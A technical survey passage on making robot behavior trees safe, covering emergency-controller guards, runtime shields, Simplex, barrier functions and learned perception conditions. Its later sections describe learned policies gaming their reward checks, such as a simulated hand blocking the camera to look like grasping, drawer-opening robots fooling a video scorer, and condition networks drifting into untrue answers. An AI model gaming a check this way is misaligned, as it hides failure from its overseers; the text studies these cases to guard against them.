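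### Where the example departs from the proof

In the earlier version, a lemma about the pendulum swaps the small and large regions. This is a mistake, because the small region has to lie inside the large one, and the algorithms in the same paper place them correctly.

A more serious problem concerns distance. While the model-based controller swings the pole up, the cart may move as far from the center as

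y_max = π²(π + u_max),

where u_max is the maximum acceleration. The emergency controller must not interrupt it, so the large region has to extend at least this far. Since π³ is about 31, the distance is more than 31 even with a very weak motor. The proof puts the obstacles another two such distances further out. But in the simulation that demonstrates the emergency controller, it takes over at a distance of 4.

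The scaled equations measure distance roughly in pole lengths, so a one-meter pole would need more than 62 meters of track to cover both directions. A smaller threshold is understandable for a demonstration, and the cart may never need that much track, since the formula gives a worst case. But with a threshold of 4, the proof no longer rules out the loop in which the emergency controller keeps interrupting the model-based one.

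Sprague and Ögren published the paper at the 2022 Conference on Decision and Control. The revision from that year corrects the swapped regions and sets separate limits for the two controllers. The model-based controller may move the cart up to y_max from the center on either side. The network may move it only half as far, at a speed of no more than √(u_max y_max). A cart that accelerates from the center at its maximum rate reaches this speed at y_max/2, and if it then brakes at its maximum rate, it stops at y_max, so the emergency controller has just enough room to stop the cart. The revision drops the simulations and the table, so there are no results for the corrected limits.

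The revised example still has a gap. The bound y_max applies to a pendulum that starts at rest, hanging straight down. The emergency controller is supposed to restore this state before it hands over control, but its commands depend only on the cart's position and speed. It can bring the cart back to the center, but it does not damp the pendulum's swing, which will continue because the model has no friction.

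If the emergency controller waits for the pole to hang still, it may never return Success, in which case the cart stays safe but the pole never gets upright. A designer could let it hand over control while the pole is still swinging, but then the bound no longer applies, and the model-based controller might run out of track. Possible solutions are an emergency controller that also damps the pole, or a bound on the cart's movement that holds from every state in which a handover can happen.

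The revised theorem on two thresholds also omits the premise that the model-based controller can't stay forever in the part of the large region where it has no guarantee. The omission doesn't affect the pendulum, whose model-based controller never gets stuck there, but a designer who applies the theorem to another system needs to restore the premise.

None of this refutes the basic design or the two original theorems, but the premises were hard to satisfy even for a frictionless pole with four variables and exactly known equations. The 2022 version also works in continuous time, where the state can't jump over a boundary. A real robot's state can do so between ticks, so an engineer has to bring back the bound on step length.

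Later work has mostly extended the theory. Sprague and Ögren's 2023 convergence theorem covers this design as a special case. The network and the emergency controller can form a cycle in its graph, and the time limit ensures that the state eventually leaves the cycle. Sprague's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Critical Robotic Systems*, places the design in a wider theory of safe and convergent trees. It also describes the control system of a real underwater vehicle, but uses the vehicle to confirm the advantages of modularity, not the safety of a guarded network.

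No one appears to have published a hardware test of the three-part tree. Mayr's *Safe Learning of Robot Behaviors defined by Black-Box Policies (e.g. Neural Nets)* (2022) proposed a student project with a similar guard for a robot arm. The network would move the arm freely inside a fixed space, and the robot would abort and start a recovery behavior if the arm left that space. Ögren also has a research project on combining reinforcement learning with guarantees of safety and convergence, but its description in Digital Futures' *Using Behavior Trees to combine the efficiency of reinforcement learning* gives only the project's aims.

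### When there is no trusted controller

Sprague and Ögren openly assume that a reliable model-based controller already exists, and they add the network to save time or effort. But engineers often turn to learning because they can't write a controller that works. The assumption suits many games, where a designer can write a crude routine that always gets a character through a door, but it suits robots less well. In their 2023 paper, Sprague and Ögren point out that models only approximate the real world and that grasping is a research field of its own.

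The design can still help with part of a task. In the warehouse, an engineer could probably write a slow but dependable version of Move to goal that follows a planned path and keeps the suction on. A learned version could then run first, with a time limit. It would be much harder to write a version of Grasp that provably picks up every item in every position, and without one, nothing guarantees that the robot will ever hold the item.

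Safety depends only on having an emergency controller that can always keep the robot out of danger, not on the model-based controller. An emergency controller is often easier to write than one that completes the task. For the pendulum, it only has to brake the cart. But it isn't always easy to write, since a walking robot, for example, can't simply freeze in the middle of a step.

If no trusted controller is available when the time limit expires, the subtree can return Failure instead of letting the network run forever. The rest of the tree can then choose another item or call a person. This guarantees that the subtree returns Success or Failure within a known time, provided that the emergency controller also finishes.

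A second network could serve as the backup, and tests might show that the pair succeeds more often than either network alone. But the theorem still wouldn't apply, and two networks trained on similar data may well fail in the same states.

The remaining option is to prove something about the learned controller itself. Sprague and Ögren cite work by Berkenkamp and colleagues, whose method estimates the region that a policy is guaranteed not to leave, and improves both the estimate and the policy while the system stays inside that region. Proving that the system stays in a region doesn't prove that it reaches a goal in bounded time. But if engineers could prove both for a learned Grasp, it could replace the model-based controller, and a faster network could run ahead of it.

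## Safety guards in a tree compared with runtime shields

The emergency controller in Sprague and Ögren's tree can help only if *Safety OK?* fails early enough. Suppose a robot drives toward a wall at its top speed of 2 meters per second. It can brake at 2 m/s², and it ticks its tree ten times a second. Its braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 meter.

It can also travel 0.2 meters between ticks, so the guard has to trigger at a distance of at least 1.2 meters.

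If the engineer sets the threshold to 0.5 meters, the condition returns Failure as written and the tree switches to the emergency brake on the same tick, but the robot still hits the wall at 1.4 to 1.7 meters per second. This guard is not safeguarding in the sense used earlier, because no emergency controller can stop the robot in the remaining distance. The same threshold would be enough for a robot with a top speed of about 1.2 meters per second.

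A guard switches from one controller to another based on the current state. A shield checks each action against a model of what could follow and blocks only the actions that could lead to a violation.

The two differ when the robot is 1.1 meters from the wall. A guard set at 1.2 meters has already handed control to the emergency brake. A shield would block a command to keep going, because the robot would then have 0.9 meters left and need 1 meter to stop. But it would still let the policy brake at half strength for one tick, since the robot would then be moving at 1.9 meters per second with 0.905 meters left and would need 0.9025 meters to stop.

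### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning. Their method treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment:

1. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for how a system may behave over time. Software converts it into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that keeps track of whether the requirement still holds.
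2. The engineers build a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. The model must include everything the environment might do that matters for safety, but it needs no probabilities.
3. The automaton and the model together form the game. In each round the environment picks what happens and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.
4. An algorithm works backward from the unsafe states. It marks a state as dangerous if the environment can force the agent from there into an unsafe or dangerous state, whatever the agent does. When it finds no more such states, the unmarked ones form the winning region.
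5. In each state, the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

One of their examples is a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 liters per second, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because at 94 liters three seconds of inflow could fill it. The algorithm found this limit by searching a game with 602 states, without an engineer having to supply it. Computing the shield took less than a second. For the robot and the wall, the same kind of search would find the 1.2-meter margin to within the model's resolution.

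A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses, or check its choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the list is simple to add when the learning algorithm accepts a mask of forbidden actions. Replacing actions works with any policy, including one that has finished training.

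A worst-case model can be too strict. If a forklift might swerve at any moment, hardly any action near it is certain to be safe. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore used a model with probabilities. The risk of action a in state s over the next h steps is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P is the probability of reaching each one. The last term is the probability of a violation in the remaining steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a chosen limit ε. If every action exceeds the limit, the designer needs a fallback, such as braking or taking the least risky action.

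The limit applies to each decision separately. An agent that takes a 1% risk a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one violation, even if the shield correctly approved every action under a 1% limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can always keep total risk within a limit without restricting some safe policies. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and one that always ends in disaster, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in one room stays within the limit, but one that chooses it in both rooms exceeds it. The shield's decision depends only on the current room, so to enforce the limit it has to block a choice that a safe policy might make. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that keep total risk within the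 limit by taking the agent's earlier choices into account. These shields become less restrictive as they process more recorded runs, though they can require a great many runs.

### Simplex and barrier functions

The Simplex architecture shares features with both guards and shields. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running. Its decision module chooses between a trusted and an untrusted controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this module monitors both the state and the untrusted controller's proposed actions. It can therefore check actions as a shield does, but it responds by switching controllers, as a guard does.

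The switch has to happen while the safe controller can still prevent a violation. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, call the states where it can the recoverable region. For a rover whose safe controller simply brakes, this region contains the states in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The decision module can simulate the proposed command for one time step, or calculate every state the system could reach in that step, and switch if the result lies outside the region. A cruder method shrinks the region by the largest change possible in one step and switches whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique. It doesn't use the proposed command, so it amounts to a guard with the 0.2-meter margin built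 in.

Control barrier functions, which Ögren and Sprague use to keep an action inside its convergence set, adjust the command without switching controllers. If h(x) is zero or more in every safe state, the filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For the robot and the wall, let h be the distance in meters and set α(h) = h. The robot may then approach at up to 2 meters per second when it is 2 meters away, and at up to half a meter per second when it is half a meter away. Following this limit never takes more than 2 m/s² of braking. The robot starts to slow down earlier than with a well-placed guard, but it needs no emergency stop. Unlike a shield, the filter doesn't need a search through a finite model. Instead, the engineer has to know the equations of motion and find a suitable h.

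*Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions* (Özkahraman and Ögren, 2020) puts such filters inside a behavior tree. The tree is a Sequence of goals in order of priority, and each goal is a Fallback of a condition and an action that makes it true. Every condition has the form h(x) ≥ 0, so the same function is both a check in the tree and a constraint on the actions further right. Each action issues the allowed command closest to the one it would otherwise issue.

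In one simulation, a vehicle had to reach a point while keeping a preferred distance from obstacles. Without the filters, it kept driving into the area it was meant to avoid, and the tree kept moving it out, until its battery ran out. With the filters, it followed the edge of the area. When the battery was too low for the detour, the vehicle gave up the preferred distance, the lowest-priority constraint, and reached the goal.

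In a second simulation, three vehicles surveyed the seabed, and each had to stay within radio range of another while surveying. When two of them went to charge while the third was still surveying, the filter had the odd side effect of making the third follow them. The vehicles completed the mission, but the simulation provides little evidence about braking because it modeled them as points that can change velocity instantly.

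### Models, ticks and progress

A guard needs a trusted emergency controller and a bound on how far the state can move between ticks, while a shield needs a model of everything relevant to safety. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Leaving irrelevant details out of the model reduces the number of states. For example, the model for a shield against collisions in the warehouse could omit the item and the robot's arm and include only the positions and speeds of the robot and the forklift.

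A shield's safety proof also depends on a correct model of the environment. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the agent wins automatically if the environment does something that the model rules out, so the proof doesn't cover a forklift that drives faster than the engineers assumed. Rietz and colleagues avoided building a model by learning their constraints from data, and they list model-based constraints as future work. Both guards and shields depend on correct readings of the current state, which are harder to ensure when a neural network provides them.

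None of the methods removes the delay between ticks. Özkahraman and Ögren note that a tree may switch controllers up to one tick late. The barrier inequality also assumes that the command can change continuously. A shield accounts for the delay only if the time step in its model matches the real one, so a slow network can undermine a shield as well as a guard's safety margin.

A shield leaves the agent at least one action in every state of the winning region, but that action may be to wait. In the traditional Simplex architecture, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Phan and colleagues return control to the network when a simulation predicts that the network won't soon trigger another switch, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Özkahraman and Ögren can guarantee that their tree satisfies all N goals within N × T, where T is the time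 limit for each action, provided that the goals never conflict and each action makes steady progress within the constraints. The vehicle that gave up its preferred distance had conflicting goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to it.

### Training behind a filter

A filter active during training changes what the policy learns. In Alshiekh and colleagues' driving simulation, a shielded car learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues also argue that a learning algorithm that converges without a shield will converge with one, because the environment and a fixed shield together form another environment of the same kind.

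*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that training with a safety filter improves final performance and reduces chattering, the rapid back-and-forth corrections that occur when a policy keeps pushing against its filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter doesn't lower the performance a policy eventually reaches, as long as the filter is permissive enough.

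But a policy may learn to rely on the filter. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum controllers for a million time steps in two ways. In one, the safe controller replaced each unrecoverable command, and the policy learned from the replacement. In the other, the policy received a penalty for the command, and the run ended safely. When tested from 1,000 starting states, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, while the penalized policies never did.

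*CBF-RL* (2025) found the same pattern with barrier functions. A policy trained with only a filter performed much worse when the filter was removed, while one that also had a safety term in its reward could reach its goal without the filter. An engineer who trains a learned action with a filter should therefore keep the filter on the finished robot or penalize unsafe commands during training. If constraints are added only after training, the policy may succeed less often because it never learned to work within them.

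### Making a shield readable

An engineer can read a guard directly from the tree. A shield is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for every state, without giving reasons. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, to explain such tables. The decision trees don't control the agent.

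The explanation has three levels. A first tree sorts states into safe, where all actions are allowed; critical, where only some are; dangerous, where every action exceeds the risk limit; and unsafe, where a violation has already happened. For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows. If a user asks why the shield blocks a particular action, a third tree shows what could happen. In a grid world with slippery ice, the shield stopped the agent from moving north from one square. The third tree showed paths from there into a hole with a combined probability of 0.08, above the limit of 0.075.

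Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees in nodes. The second-level figures are averages:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Single decision tree | First-level tree | Second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
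| Taxiing aircraft, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with a tree. Splitting that tree into levels helps most in the larger tasks. The first-level trees classify every state correctly, so their small size does not come from approximation. They depend partly on questions that people supply, such as how far away the nearest car in the same lane is. Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand the explanations, and a tree with 57 nodes still takes some study.

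An engineer could also turn rules from the first-level tree into guard conditions for a behavior tree, with thresholds that come from a model instead of a guess. In one illustration, a state is critical when an obstacle is between 3 and 10 meters away.

### Monitors that a tree can act on

An ordinary condition checks only the present state, so it can't check a requirement like "never turn straight back", which depends on the previous move. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) shows how a designer can write such a requirement as a temporal logic formula and place a monitor for it in the tree.

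Their software converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. The automaton may have several transitions available at each step, so the monitor tracks the set of states the automaton could be in and updates it as the robot acts. If the set becomes empty, the run has violated the formula. If the set contains an accepting state in which the automaton can remain whatever happens next, the formula is certain to hold. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown". The tree can respond to each verdict differently, and the monitor can reset after a violation to continue checking the run.

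They tested this on a simulated drone that flies across a grid with obstacles. The drone flew reliably when it moved one square at a time, but when it moved two, it could crash or get stuck flying back and forth. One monitor checks whether the next move would end on an obstacle, like a shield that looks one move ahead. The other checks for 180-degree turns. If either detects a violation, the tree shortens the move to one square, which avoids the obstacle or breaks the loop. Unlike Simplex, this approach doesn't need a second controller.

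Before each move, the drone needs to know whether the move would violate a safety rule. Serbinowska and colleagues tried monitors generated by Copilot, a NASA tool, but the one for 180-degree turns reported each violation a step late.

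## When the condition that guards the tree is itself learned

If a neural network is used to classify camera images by whether the robot is safe, nobody knows in advance which images it will get wrong, whereas a monitor that reports every violation one step late is wrong in a predictable way.

Sprague and Ögren's theorems use the true state x, but a condition on a real robot has to use a sensor reading y = h(x, e), where e is whatever else affects the reading, such as fog, glare or a dirty lens.

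### Where the safety proof fails

Take Sequence(T₁, T₂) again, where T₁ is a Fallback of *Safety OK?* and an emergency controller, and T₂ can be anything. Let S₁ be the set of states in which T₁ ought to return Success. The dangerous errors make up the false-safe region:

B = {(x, e) : the classifier returns Success, but x is not in S₁}

T₂'s steps are still shorter than d, because their length depends on the motors and not on the camera, so T₂ can't jump from S₁ over the surrounding region I. But the safety proof also requires T₁ to take over as soon as the state is in I, and this doesn't happen in B. The classifier returns Success, so T₂ keeps control and takes its next step from inside I, where the proof doesn't limit how close T₂ may come to the obstacle.

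If I is only d wide, a single miss can cause a collision. A wider region gives the classifier more chances. With a threshold of 3 meters instead of 1.2, the robot in the wall example gets ten ticks at which braking would still prevent the collision.

False alarms can also affect safety. The definition of a safeguarding tree covers runs of the emergency controller that start in I, but a false alarm starts the controller in S₁, where nobody has proved anything about it. This hardly matters if the controller only brakes, but one that backs away from a falsely detected forklift might hit a shelf.

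### Error rates over many ticks

Suppose the classifier misses the danger in 2% of images, and the robot gets ten ticks before the point of no return. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing all ten is

0.02¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷,

which is negligible. If they are fully correlated, so that a classifier that misses the first image also misses the other nine, the probability is 2%, or one approach in fifty.

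Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the second figure is often the better guide. Even a little correlation is enough to make the first one badly wrong. Suppose glare affects 1% of approaches and makes the classifier miss 90% of images in them, while in all other approaches it misses 1.1%. The average miss rate is still about 2%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now about 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or one in 290.

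A test on shuffled images can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only the average. Engineers have to test whole approaches, which takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than one approach in a thousand, they need about 3,000 approaches without a complete miss.

Checking the condition more often also creates more chances for false alarms. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 1% at ten ticks a second stops the robot about six times a minute. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces this to about one stop every 17 minutes, but it delays each real stop by one tick, during which the robot above travels 0.2 meters. If a shadow on the floor causes the first false alarm, the same shadow will be in the next image and will probably cause a second.

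### How well learned conditions work

Published tests of learned conditions are mostly small. In *VLM-driven Behavior Tree for Context-aware Task Planning*, a humanoid robot in a café had to clear two cups, one with coffee and one empty. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, checked the condition "cup contains liquid". The robot chose the right branch for both cups in 8 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

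In both failures, the model mistook a coffee stain in the empty cup for liquid, although the picture was clear. The robot then tried to pour out the empty cup, which did no harm. Mistaking a cup of coffee for an empty cup would have put coffee in the trash. Looking again wouldn't have helped much, since the stain would still have been there.

Suzuki and colleagues did not measure the errors of their smoothie robot's conditions separately, but they explain why a false Success can do more harm than a false Failure. A false Failure uses up at most the remaining retries, but a false Success sends the tree on to the next step, and nothing limits the consequences. They therefore recommend returning Failure when the model is uncertain.

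Their figures also show that a condition makes more errors when the action it checks is unreliable, because it has more failures to misjudge. The robot got the strawberry into the blender in only 3 of 10 attempts, and the tree allowed three attempts. If the condition recognized every success but also accepted 10% of failures, the robot would have a 61% chance of adding the strawberry, a 25% chance of calling for staff, and a 14% chance of carrying on without the strawberry. That 14% is higher than the condition's 10% error rate on failures.

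Models made for robotics make similar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer correctly. The wording of a condition also matters. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision-language models can give contradictory scores to the same run when the instruction is paraphrased.

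Some systems avoid relying on learned conditions during development. The planning framework *CABTO* checks each step against the ground truth and uses a vision-language model only as an optional cross-check. This works in a simulator, which can supply the ground truth, but not in a warehouse.

### Training a small network to check conditions

Large models are also slow, and a condition can't return Running while it computes. Moon and Cohen (2026), in *Lightweight and Faithful Visual Condition Checking in Behavior Trees*, replace the large model with one small network of 6.6 million parameters. It answers every question in their trees, such as "Is the target object directly in front of the agent?", from the current image.

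The network first learns to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's answers from 1,000 or 10,000 labels, depending on the task. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to increase the reward for completing the task, with a term in each update that penalizes the network for departing from GPT-4.1-mini's answers. The reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so it is hard to tell which answer earned it. Moon and Cohen therefore treat all the answers in one pass through the tree as a single decision.

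They tested this on seven simple visual tasks: three card and number games, two sizes of a grid with holes in the ice, and two tasks in which an agent goes to an object or picks it up. An earlier workshop version of the paper gives these averages:

| How the conditions learned | Task success | Agreement with GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini itself | 84.89% | 100% |
| Imitation only | 59.75% | 90.35% |
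| Reward only | 47.29% | 67.51% |
| Both, weak penalty for departing from the labels | 79.89% | 89.50% |
| Both, strong penalty | 77.96% | 91.89% |

The small networks trained on both signals take about 0.09 seconds per episode, compared with 63 seconds for GPT-4.1-mini. This is a good result for the games, but disagreement on about one answer in ten would be far too much for a guard, since even a 2% miss rate can cause problems.

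Moon and Cohen call the second column accuracy, but it measures agreement with another model, which can be wrong too. When GPT-4.1-mini answered every question, the tree reached the goal in only 82% of episodes on the larger ice grid. The whole map is visible there and moves are deterministic, so either some of the answers were wrong or the handwritten tree was.

The networks trained only on reward are the most interesting for safety. On the smaller ice grid, they reached the goal in 97.75% of episodes but agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 73.09% of answers. They had learned to give whatever answer led to a useful action, whether or not it was true, which Moon and Cohen call semantic drift. The tree still looks readable, but its labels no longer describe what the conditions check. A condition that works in one tree may also fail in another.

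Engineers shouldn't train a guard on the task reward alone, because returning Success lets the robot continue with the task and earn that reward.

### Training a policy against a learned check

Even if the classifier stays fixed, a policy can learn to exploit its errors. In the best-known case, from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human feedback. People chose the better of two short video clips, and a neural network, which DeepMind (2017) calls a "reward predictor", learned from their choices and supplied the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

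The robot didn't need any concept of deception for this. Training makes behavior more common if it scores well, for whatever reason. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use a standard formula to show how. If training maximizes the reward r but penalizes the policy for moving too far from its starting point π₀, the best policy gives each possible run τ the probability

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

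where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Now let r be 1 when a learned condition returns Success and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 10% of the initial policy's runs really succeed and another 2% only look successful. The formula multiplies both shares by the same factor. Under strong training almost every run passes the check, and one in six of them is a false success. The condition hasn't changed, but false successes have gone from 2% of all runs to 17%. The share can rise further if looking successful is easier to learn than succeeding, because real training also produces new behavior.

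Luo and colleagues measured this effect with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained its policy with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training with Robometer.

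Robometer's published training method includes a success test that is effectively a condition. It ends the run when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In Luo and colleagues' data, the test accepted 73% of real successes and 89% of failures involving the wrong drawer.

Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The first figure, the usual measure of accuracy, hid the problem because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognize.

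Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, using a model's judgment as the only reward. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the policies learned behavior that only looked successful. With a judge the researchers trained for the purpose, the robots reached that rate on 24 tasks. All the judges tended to miss brief events, misjudge partly visible objects, and give credit for being close to the goal. When the researchers left failed attempts out of their own judge's training videos, policies exploited it more often. A learned *Have item?* condition should therefore be trained on many images of a gripper right next to the item but not holding it.

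These experiments concern checks for success, but the argument also applies to guards. If a policy loses reward whenever *Safe from forklift?* returns Failure, it can avoid the loss by keeping its distance or by approaching from an angle at which the camera misses the forklift. The guard's error rate may then be much higher than the rate measured before the policy was trained.

Luo and colleagues propose a test for this before training starts. Engineers run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with the average score of the runs those failures could replace. For the drawer, wrong-object failures averaged 0.61 and all runs averaged 0.32, so the test predicted trouble. Its predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and seven of them were made in advance. The test needs 120 to 512 labeled runs, compared with 5,040 runs for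 one round of training, but someone has to think of the relevant type of failure first.

They fixed this by putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place after each simulated run, then rendering the images again and scoring those. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and wrong-drawer failures no longer rose significantly. An engineer who has a simulator can often more simply compute the condition from the true state during training and use the learned version only on the finished robot.

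### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on the sensor's error. If a distance estimate is never off by more than 0.3 meters, the engineer can raise the guard's threshold by 0.3 meters, and the false-safe region is empty. This works well for simple sensors, such as a battery gauge. Colledanchise and Ögren give an example in which the first subtree keeps the battery from running out and the second can do anything. If the gauge had a known maximum error, the robot would only need to start charging a little earlier. A neural network that processes camera images usually has no such limit on its error.

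A calibrated network gives something weaker. Of the images it rates 98% likely to be safe, 98% are safe. But this is an average over the test data, so the unsafe 2% may all come from the same dark aisle.

Conformal prediction turns test errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. With 999 test cases, an engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 990th. The error in a new case will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 99%, however the network works. The method assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the test cases and that the order of the cases doesn't matter. Successive images from one approach don't meet this assumption, so each test case should be a whole approach, represented by its largest error. The bound then covers every tick of a new approach, but it can still fail in up to one approach in a hundred. It no longer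 applies once a retrained policy leads the robot into different situations.

A perception contract connects the error bound to the safety proof. For each true state x, it specifies a set M(x) of possible sensor outputs. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two requirements:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment the contract covers, the network's output lies in M(x).
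- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the system in a safe set for every output in M(x).

At run time, the robot has the output y but not the state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse to estimate all the states that could have produced y. The robot then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the actual state. In a behavior tree, *Safety OK?* would return Success only if all of these states were in S₁.

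They tested this on simulated cars that used cameras to stay in their lane and keep their distance. The original system became unsafe in 45 scenarios, and the correction prevented this in 33 of them. It increased the average driving time by only 2.8%. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to conformance, which they can only estimate from data. So the second requirement can be proved, but the first still depends on testing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), an earlier study of aircraft landing by camera, used contracts to identify conditions, such as a low sun, that might make the system unsafe. A designer could add a check for these conditions to the tree.

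The less often a second sensor fails at the same time as the first, the more it helps. If each sensor misses 2% of dangers and the misses are independent, 0.04% of dangers get past both. If the same glare blinds both, 2% still do, so a second camera is a weaker backup than a laser scanner or a bumper switch. Stopping whenever either sensor reports danger also nearly doubles the false alarms, from six a minute to almost twelve in the example above.

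Hysteresis, as in the two thresholds of Sprague and Ögren's emergency controller, also prevents rapid switching when a noisy reading hovers around a single threshold, if the noise is smaller than the gap between the two. But their proof assumes both thresholds apply to the true state. If the camera doesn't detect the forklift at all, neither threshold has any effect.

Suzuki and colleagues' rule of returning Failure when in doubt adds almost no overhead, but whether Failure is the cautious answer depends on how the designer words the condition. For *Safe from forklift?*, Failure stops the robot. If the condition were instead *Forklift nearby?*, with the emergency stop after it in a Sequence, Failure would skip the stop and let the robot drive on. For *Have item?*, neither answer is always cautious, since a false Failure could make a robot that is already holding the item try to grasp it again.

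## Training an action against its postcondition, and how the policy can game it

A policy can learn the wrong behavior from a postcondition even when the sensor behind it is always right. Suppose *Have item?* returns Success whenever the item is at least 3 centimeters above the floor. A hand-written Grasp makes this condition true by lifting the item. A policy rewarded for making it true might instead tip the item up against a shelf without grasping it.

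Engineers still have a good reason to train an action against its postcondition, since designing a reward is hard and software can already check the postcondition.

### Building a tree backward from its goal

Many trees get their postconditions from a design method called backward chaining, which Colledanchise, Almeida and Ögren introduced to behavior trees in *Towards Blended Reactive Planning and Acting using Behavior Trees* (2016). It starts from a list of actions, each with its preconditions and postconditions. In their example, a robot has to put a cube in a goal area, and the first version of the tree is the single condition *Cube at goal?*. When this fails, the planner looks for an action with that postcondition, finds Place, and replaces the condition with a small tree:

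```
Fallback
├─ Cube at goal?
└─ Sequence: Holding cube?, Near goal?, Place
```

If *Holding cube?* fails next, the planner replaces it with another small tree that ends in the action Pick. After four such replacements, the robot can do the whole task. Rietz and colleagues designed their warehouse tree the same way.

A new action can conflict with an old one. When a sphere blocks the robot's path, the planner adds a subtree for moving the sphere. Moving the sphere requires an empty hand, but the robot is holding the cube, so the planner shifts the new subtree to the left until it comes before picking up the cube. The planner assumes that an order without conflicts exists.

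Comparing each action's listed effects with the conditions that other actions need reveals conflicts between them, but a learned action can also have unlisted effects, such as letting go of an item on the way to the goal.

For a backward-chained tree to converge, Sprague and Ögren require that any condition no action can achieve always holds. As in the earlier convergence theorem, each action must also achieve its postcondition in bounded time without violating certain other conditions, which here can be read from the tree.

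### Active constraint conditions

The game character that got stuck between a cow and a fire comes from the Minecraft example of Kartašev and colleagues. Slightly simplified, its tree looks like this:

```
Sequence
├─ Fallback: Safe from fire?, Escape fire
├─ Fallback: Safe from hostiles?, Defeat hostile
└─ Fallback
   ├─ Not hungry?
   └─ Sequence
      ├─ Fallback
      │  ├─ Has food?
      │  └─ Sequence
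      │     ├─ Fallback: Has sword?, Craft sword
      │     ├─ Fallback
      │     │  ├─ Close to cow?
      │     │  └─ Sequence: Can see cow?, Chase cow
      │     └─ Kill cow
      └─ Eat
```

*Chase cow* runs only while *Close to cow*, *Has food* and *Not hungry* all fail. These are the goals it works toward, and *Close to cow* is its own postcondition. Its precondition, *Can see cow*, must succeed, and so must its active constraint conditions, *Safe from fire*, *Safe from hostiles* and *Has sword*.

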